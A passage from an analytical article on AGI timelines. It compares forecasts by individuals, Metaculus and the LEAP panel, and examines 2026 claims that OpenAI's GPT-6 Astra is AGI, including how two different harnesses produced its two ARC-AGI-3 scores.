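| Shane Legg | 50% chance by 2028 | AGI, undefined in the remark |
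| Sam Altman | "Probably" by January 2029 | AGI, undefined in the remark |
| Demis Hassabis | 2028 to 2030 | AI that can invent important scientific hypotheses |
| Yann LeCun | 2034 at the earliest | Human-level AI |
| Andrej Karpathy | About 2035 | AI that does any economically valuable task at least as well as a person |
| Gary Marcus | Not in 2026 or 2027 | AGI, undefined in the remark |

Musk has changed his date the most, from 2029 at the latest to the end of 2025 and then to 2026. He also raised the standard from an AI smarter than any single human to one that beats every human at everything. If his "for sure" means 100% and no such system exists by the end of December, his Brier score will be 1, the worst possible.

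Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, seems hardly to have changed his date. On his blog at the end of 2011, he gave a distribution of dates centred on 2028. In 2025 he said there was now a 50% chance of AGI "in the next 3 years", which gives the same year. His definition is less clear. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite a 2007 paper in which Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. That definition describes a scale but doesn't specify the point at which a machine becomes an AGI.

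OpenAI, Altman's company, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But according to 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Altman complained that the term was extremely vague and came close to calling it an irrelevant marketing term. He may be right, but abandoning the term would make his own forecast harder to check.

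Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, set an unusually specific test for AGI. He wants a system to come up with something like the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, or to work out relativity with only the information Einstein had. He said proving existing hypotheses would not be enough, so the proofs OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 would not satisfy him, even if mathematicians accept them all.

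LeCun and Karpathy gave similar dates for different reasons. In September 2026, LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*), so in his view the field still has to find another method. Karpathy, in the interview on agents discussed earlier, called the remaining problems difficult but "tractable". 吴 adds that Karpathy expects AGI to blend smoothly into existing growth, so people may be unable to identify the turning point even in hindsight. If so, nobody will be able to check his date to the nearest year.

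### How individuals moved their dates

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks the same forecasters over time. This is a better guide to how opinion has changed than isolated quotations, because different people get quoted each year. Its chart covers 13 people, among them Amodei, Hassabis, Kokotajlo, Todd and Cotra, as well as the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself. To be included, a forecaster must have published at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty.

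The forecasts must also use roughly the same definition, that most purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer. The dates moved as follows:

- **2023 to early 2025:** Most moved earlier. Tamay Besiroglu was an exception.
- **During 2025:** Amodei, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic, Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved later. Only Todd moved earlier.
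- **January to April 2026:** Everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

The tracker's author connects the latest shift with Anthropic's rapid progress. He also points out that forecasters who reason well should not be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next. Someone who expects next month's news to bring her predicted date forward already has a reason to bring it forward today. Two reversals in three years could mean the evidence changed direction twice, or that people reacted too strongly to the latest models.

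The agreement in 2026 is also less impressive than it looks. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Jurkovic and Thomas Larsen all worked on *AI 2027* or belong to the group behind it, and most of the others probably read the same blogs. The chart's author chose people he thinks have the best track records, and sceptics such as Marcus and LeCun are not on it.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), a version of the chart that its author does not plan to update, relies heavily on his judgement. He rounded the forecasts to four dates, guessed some of the ranges, and was "pretty generous" about definitions, even counting the "superhuman coder" from *AI 2027* as AGI. Lifland's forecasts suggest how much the choice of definition could matter. In 2025 his median dates were May 2031 for an automated coder, March 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher and July 2034 for superintelligence, so choosing a different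 milestone could move his date by about three years without any change in his opinion.

### The two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids some of this trouble by asking everyone the same two questions about AGI. In both, a single system has to meet four criteria. The system must be unified enough to explain, for example, how it reached one of its answers, so a developer can't bundle four specialised programs together.

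Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, opened the easier question in January 2020. Its original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a system to:

1. reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots
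2. score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd problems, which ask, for example, what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big"
3. reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
4. explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using only the screen and the controls, after less than 100 hours of play

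The third criterion may be hard to verify, because a model trained on most of the public web has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, whether or not it needed them to do well on the test.

The harder question opened that August as Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy on another forecasting site, lists its criteria. The system must:

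1. pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask it and everyone can send text, images and audio files
2. control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions
3. average at least 90% on MMLU, the set of exam questions in Steinhardt's contest, with no subject below 75%
4. solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, on the first attempt

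The requirement to handle images and sound, though not live video, makes the Turing test much harder than a typed chat. A judge could send a photograph and ask what is funny about it, send a recording and ask which speaker is annoyed, or ask for a voice message in reply. The system must also hide its strengths, since answering a very hard mathematics question in ten seconds would reveal that it is a machine.

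80,000 Hours considers the harder definition both too strict and too lax. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind other areas of AI, but does not require long independent work or new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet all four criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The table gives the median predicted date for each Metaculus question at different times. The figures up to 2023 are from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the rest are from dated copies of Metaculus pages.

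| When | Easier question | Harder question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | The Decoder |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| About spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| 22 February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
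| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Both medians moved earlier by decades between 2020 and 2023, though only about twenty people were forecasting on the easier question at the start, compared with 1,800 in October 2026. The harder question's median then shifted later by more than three years between February and October 2025. By July 2026 it had begun to move earlier again, while the easier question's median was still moving later.

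Between July and October 2026, the median date for the easier question moved almost a year earlier, and the median for the harder question moved about two years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced its mathematical results in that period, which may explain the change. The harder question's median was still seven months later than in February 2025.

In the October figures for the easier question, forecasters put a 25% chance on a date no later than 23 September 2026, which had already passed. The question resolves to the day developers first publicly described the system, even if the judges rule on it much later, so forecasters were giving about a one-in-four chance that an already announced system would turn out to qualify.

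### The LEAP panel's date of 2050

The experts on the LEAP panel expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that their median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The survey closed in May 2026, before Astra's release.

Under the institute's definition, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

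The 2050 date is also conditional. The institute asked how likely it was that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when they would agree if they did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

An unconditional date would be later. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. To reach 50% overall, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which gives a date of about 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the fairly large chance they give that AGI won't arrive this century.

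This is hard to reconcile with the survey of AI researchers discussed earlier, whose latest date for HLMI was 2042. HLMI includes physical tasks, so one would expect it to take longer. Part of the difference may arise because LEAP asked its members when their colleagues would agree that AGI had arrived, and a majority could take years to accept that. The panel's experts may also be cautious. They gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks. AI would have reached that level around September 2026 if the trend described earlier had continued.

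### Claims that AGI has arrived

Claims that AGI already existed predate Astra. An essay in *Nature* made that argument in early 2026. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues objected that such claims confuse high scores on known tasks with the ability to cope with new ones, and that some writers had weakened the definition until current systems met it.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in the spring that AGI had been achieved. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that he meant an agent that could make a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said around the same time that he was "70 to 80% there".

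Brockman went further when OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. He told reporters that people might look back and decide AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

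The journalist Kevin Roose predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 at least one AI company would claim to have created AGI. Brockman's remark comes close to fulfilling that prediction, but he was speaking for himself and, in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), left open whether the model that counts as AGI is "this model, the last one, or the next one". Roose's prediction that a company would make the claim was much easier to check than a prediction about AGI itself. He also expected the broader point behind the claim to be true, which is still disputed.

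### Why Astra has two scores

Much of the argument in September was about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games, but the best model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

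ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, got these scores with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each game screen to the model and each move back to the game. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept nothing from one move to the next except the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning and compressed long conversations to fit the model's input limit.

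The two well-known scores also come from different settings for how long the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the "high" setting, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so its trouble with the Standard harness seems to have been mostly in keeping track of what it had learned.

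OpenAI had argued for these features before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the argument has some merit. The people who tested the games for ARC Prize had no notepad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

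A fair comparison between models still has to use the same harness for both. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a large improvement over Sol in a few months.

### ARC Prize and Marcus on whether Astra is AGI

ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and expects a future AGI to solve the games with the Standard harness. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI had arrived.

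It got one forecast wrong. Before the launch, it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, because an AI might need far more moves to work out a game. On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter used fewer moves than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many.

Marcus called Astra a genuine advance on the day of its release. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew how it worked or how robust its new abilities were, and expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world work. He also complained that enthusiasts had received early access but sceptics had not. After Huang's post, Marcus accused him of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

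ARC Prize found that Astra had written itself compact symbolic notes about the objects and rules in each game. Marcus felt vindicated, because he has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world. But he has also argued that language models have inherent limits, and if Astra is mainly a language model, its notes count against that view. Outsiders can't tell whether it is, because OpenAI has not explained enough about how Astra works.

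His own standard for AGI is also debatable, because its ten criteria include prize-level work and most people would fail it too. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) identifies the criteria as the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. He judged that Astra met perhaps one or two of them, though three days earlier he had written that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any.

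### One system under three definitions

The table applies three definitions to Astra. The lenient one comes from the Cybernews poll discussed earlier. The benchmark scores, except the ARC-AGI-3 result, come from 吴.

| Definition of AGI | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person (Cybernews) | 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath; fewer moves than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Arguably yes |
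| Highly autonomous and better than humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles office work; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks | Probably no |
| Meets all four criteria of the harder Metaculus question | Probably capable of the exam questions, but no known demonstration with the model car | No |

The middle verdict is the least certain because the scores come without human results for comparison, and a human office worker might also fail many of AutomationBench's tasks. Still, a system that fails more than half of them can hardly be called highly autonomous, and much of the world's economically valuable work is physical. Brockman's claim therefore looks premature by the definition in his company's charter.

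The State of AI Report's forecast for the coming year, "AGI 2027", gives a date but specifies none of these definitions, and it lacks the named event and threshold that the team says it aims for. Under the Cybernews definition, it may have come true before 2027 began. Under the harder Metaculus question, an AI-controlled robot would have to build the Ferrari by the end of 2027, and Metaculus forecasters put the chance of meeting all four criteria by March 2028 at 25%. The team has at times graded its past forecasts generously, so a remark like Brockman's might be enough for it to count this one as correct.

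### Do company dates serve fundraising?

Company heads have a reason to name early dates, since investors will pay more for a company that is about to build AGI. Marcus describes the money being spent on that premise as "literally a trillion dollar bet". 吴 argues that announcing AGI has become a way to influence investors and markets. For example, Huang mentioned in his post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's systems and that another 400,000 processors were on their way. TechSpot made this point in the title of its article, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

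A motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount someone's date, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong. People with no model to sell have named similar dates. Jurkovic's median forecast for AI that beats humans at more than 95% of intellectual work was the end of 2029, and Scott Alexander expected AI to be able to replace more than half of humans by 2030. In 2025, Amodei, who has a model to sell, moved his date later. Company heads also tend to be optimists, as noted earlier, so many of their forecasts could be both sincere and biased.

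80,000 Hours thinks company heads have been too optimistic but "among the most right about recent progress", and it guesses that AGI may come only a few years later than they say. Some of their technical forecasts came roughly true a few months late. Amodei's forecast about code did so at Anthropic, but not at most other businesses. Musk's dates have been much less accurate. Huang said in 2024 that AGI could arrive within five years, then declared twice in 2026 that it had arrived.

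Being late "but not by much" can also mean a delay of years when the forecast is longer. Todd's rule, described earlier, is that whatever company heads expect in six months takes six to 18 months. If the same proportions held for Amodei's two to three years, AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks would arrive between 2027 and 2034. The later date is close to Karpathy's.
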